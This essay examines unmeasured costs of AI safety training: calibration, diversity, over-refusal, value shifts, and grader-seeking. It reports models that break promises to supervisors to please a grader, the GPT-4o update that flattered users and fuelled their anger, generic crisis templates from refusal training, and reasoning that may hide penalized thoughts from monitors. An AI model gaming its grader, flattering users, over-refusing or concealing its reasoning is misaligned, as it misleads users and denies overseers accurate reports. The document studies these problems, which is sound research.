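The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a calibration error of 0.007 for the pretrained model on part of MMLU and 0.074 after post-training. A year earlier, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had found that a model looked badly calibrated after RLHF, but that flattening all its probabilities with a single adjustment mostly fixed this, because the probabilities still contained the information about uncertainty, on the wrong scale.

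The RLHF objective explains why this can happen. For any two answers to a prompt, its exact solution is

odds after training = odds before training × exp(reward difference / β)

Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 70% and another 30%, and these match how likely each is to be correct. If the reward model scores the first answer higher by 2β, where β is the weight of the KL penalty, training multiplies the odds by 7.4 and raises the model's confidence to 95%, although the answer is no more likely to be correct. The same effect reduces diversity, because a slight preference for one way of answering makes the others much rarer.

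A safety reward doesn't add to the problem if it gives every answer to a harmless question the same score, because the solution for that question is then the same as the control's. But real safety scores vary a little. If a cautious answer scores 0.99 and a frank one scores 0.95, training with β at 0.02 multiplies the odds of the cautious answer over the frank one by the same factor of 7.4. The formula describes perfect training with a KL penalty, so a real model may do better or worse.

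Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) made a more controlled test in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Ordinary reinforcement learning on correct answers damaged calibration. In a second version, the model also stated its confidence q, and the reward became

correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected reward is highest at q = p, so it does best by reporting its true confidence. This version was better calibrated and no less accurate, which makes it a good example of an auxiliary objective with no measured loss in the main one. It rewards honesty about uncertainty and not the avoidance of harm, so it can't show what a harmlessness reward would do.

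Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF models performed better on unfamiliar inputs than models with only supervised fine-tuning, but gave much less varied answers to the same prompt. West and Potts (2025) found that aligned models were worse than their base models at tasks that need unpredictability. The aligned models favoured 7 when asked for random numbers, and were easy to predict in simple games of strategy. Both studies examined preference training or alignment as a whole, so neither isolates the effect of a safety objective.

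Barmina and colleagues come closer, though they did not measure diversity itself. They derived thousands of training refusals from only 14 handwritten responses. A judge rated how well answers to 500 sensitive prompts fitted the user's situation, and fine-tuning lowered the average rating from 3.90 to 3.37 out of 5. The fine-tuned model often fell back on a generic crisis template and sometimes treated victims or witnesses as if they were planning a crime. The researchers blame the lack of variety in the training data, which a developer could fix without giving up the safety objective.

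### Shifts in values

Safety training might also change what a model approves of. In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) tested whether changing one of a model's values also changes others. They had four models judge actions in everyday scenarios on a five-point scale, before and after an intervention. They grouped the judgements by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include security, power, tradition and hedonism.

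Averages can hide side effects here too. Suppose an intervention raises support for security by 1, 0, 1 and 0 in four scenarios, while support for tradition changes by +0.5, −0.5, +0.5 and −0.5. The average change in support for tradition is zero, but the two sets of changes are perfectly correlated. Chen and Shen therefore compute the correlation between the shifts in every pair of values and combine the results into one score for the whole system. The score doesn't show whether the joint movement is good or bad.

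Most of the interventions were prompts with two to eight examples. The on-target gain ranged from −0.18 to 0.83, but the system score stayed between 0.09 and 0.15. With eight examples against hedonism, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.83 and scored 0.13. With two examples against stimulation, GPT-4o-mini moved 0.11 in the wrong direction and scored 0.14. If the score measured a side effect of moving a value, it should depend on how far the value moved. Some of the score may be noise, since correlations in a finite sample are almost never exactly zero. Comparing two runs of an unchanged model would show how much.

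The evidence on training comes from one small model, Qwen3-4B, which was trained to give less support to power. At the last checkpoint, DPO had a gain of 0.109 and a system score of 0.158, while supervised fine-tuning had no gain and a system score of 0.128. This fits the idea that a larger push disturbs more values, but one pair of runs can't establish it. Training a model to support power less is also somewhat different from teaching it to refuse the flatmate request.

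### Learning to please the grader

A model can behave well because it shares its developers' aims, or because it expects the grader (the automated process that scores its answers) to reward good behaviour. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, ordinary tests can't distinguish these motives. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them by changing what the model believes.

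They took checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. The other learned the reverse. Simply stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been less reliable, because some models recognise such a prompt as a test. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor:

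| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each figure is based on about 300 samples, so the growth in the difference is far larger than sampling error. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the model sided more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leaders. The effect changed little when the documents set two other parties against each other, so the late checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to documents in general.

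The run had no safety training, so the result doesn't show a cost of a safety objective. The result still matters for safety rewards because they also come from a grader. A model might refuse the flatmate request only because it expects a reward for refusing, and it would then pass every test that resembles its training. Højmark and colleagues also warn that punishing bad behaviour may only correct such a model's beliefs about what the grader rewards. Applying their method to a model trained with a safety reward and to its matched control would show whether the safety reward strengthens this reward-seeking.

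### An added reward and a sycophantic model

A well-documented case shows how an added reward can do damage that the usual tests miss. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that the company released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

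The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which was meant to make the model more useful, not safer. But people sometimes prefer an assistant that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. A reward can lose influence even if its weight stays the same. If training normalizes the total reward, as GRPO does, adding a second, uncorrelated reward with the same variance cuts the first one's correlation with the advantage from 1 to 0.71.

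The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a live comparison liked it. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its pre-release tests didn't measure it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because of the positive user data, and later called this the wrong decision.

A safety reward could weaken an existing reward in the same way. If the existing reward had kept answers frank or thorough, they might become less so while scores on knowledge and mathematics tests stayed the same.

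### Why comparing two releases can't identify the cause

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorized transactions, in realistic browsing and workplace settings. But OpenAI also saw a trend that could make the model's visible reasoning less useful for monitoring.

The comparison can't show whether training against destructive actions also taught the model to hide its thinking. Penalizing what a model writes in its visible reasoning can make that reasoning less informative, since the model may learn to leave out the penalized thoughts and act on them anyway. But the two releases may also differ in their pretraining, data, rewards and much else, any of which could have caused the difference in behaviour. To isolate the effect of the suspected objective, OpenAI would need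 to train versions of GPT-6 Astra with and without it.

Even that may not be enough when changes interact. Each change in the GPT-4o update had looked beneficial by itself, and the trouble appeared when OpenAI combined them. Four changes give 16 possible combinations to train, so developers will usually have to choose the few they have most reason to suspect.

### Which untested costs deserve a test

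A developer might object that this standard is impossible to meet, because critics can always think of another ability to test. No safety objective would then ever count as having no costs.

The mere possibility that safety training has harmed an ability isn't evidence that it has. Nobody needs to check whether refusal training has made a model worse at chess openings before releasing it as a customer service assistant. There is good reason to run a test when a known mechanism could cause harm, such as refusals being an easy way to earn a safety reward, or when similar training has caused the same problem before. High stakes can justify a test even when the other evidence is weak. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' notes should check whether safety training has made it leave out drug doses, even if no one has seen this happen.

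Over-refusal meets all of these conditions, so a claim of no cost that leaves it out is hard to take seriously. A safety reward could plausibly harm calibration, as preference training in general has done before, and developers can check for this with little extra work on benchmarks they already run. The case for testing shifts in values is weaker, because the existing measure is hard to interpret. The case for testing sycophancy was already strong before April 2025. OpenAI knew of the risk, user ratings rewarded flattery, and people were relying on ChatGPT for personal advice.

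Running more tests produces more false alarms. Even if the safety objective changed nothing, 20 independent tests at the usual 5% significance level would have a 64% chance of showing at least one apparent change. The developer should therefore check any surprising result by repeating the training with new seeds.

A list of tests will not include a problem that nobody has thought of. To find such problems, people can compare the safety-trained model with its control on a random sample of real requests, without knowing which is which, and describe any differences they notice. GPT-4o's testers noticed something wrong even without a sycophancy benchmark. A blind comparison would have shown whether others noticed it too, and examining the answers they disliked could have led to a proper test.
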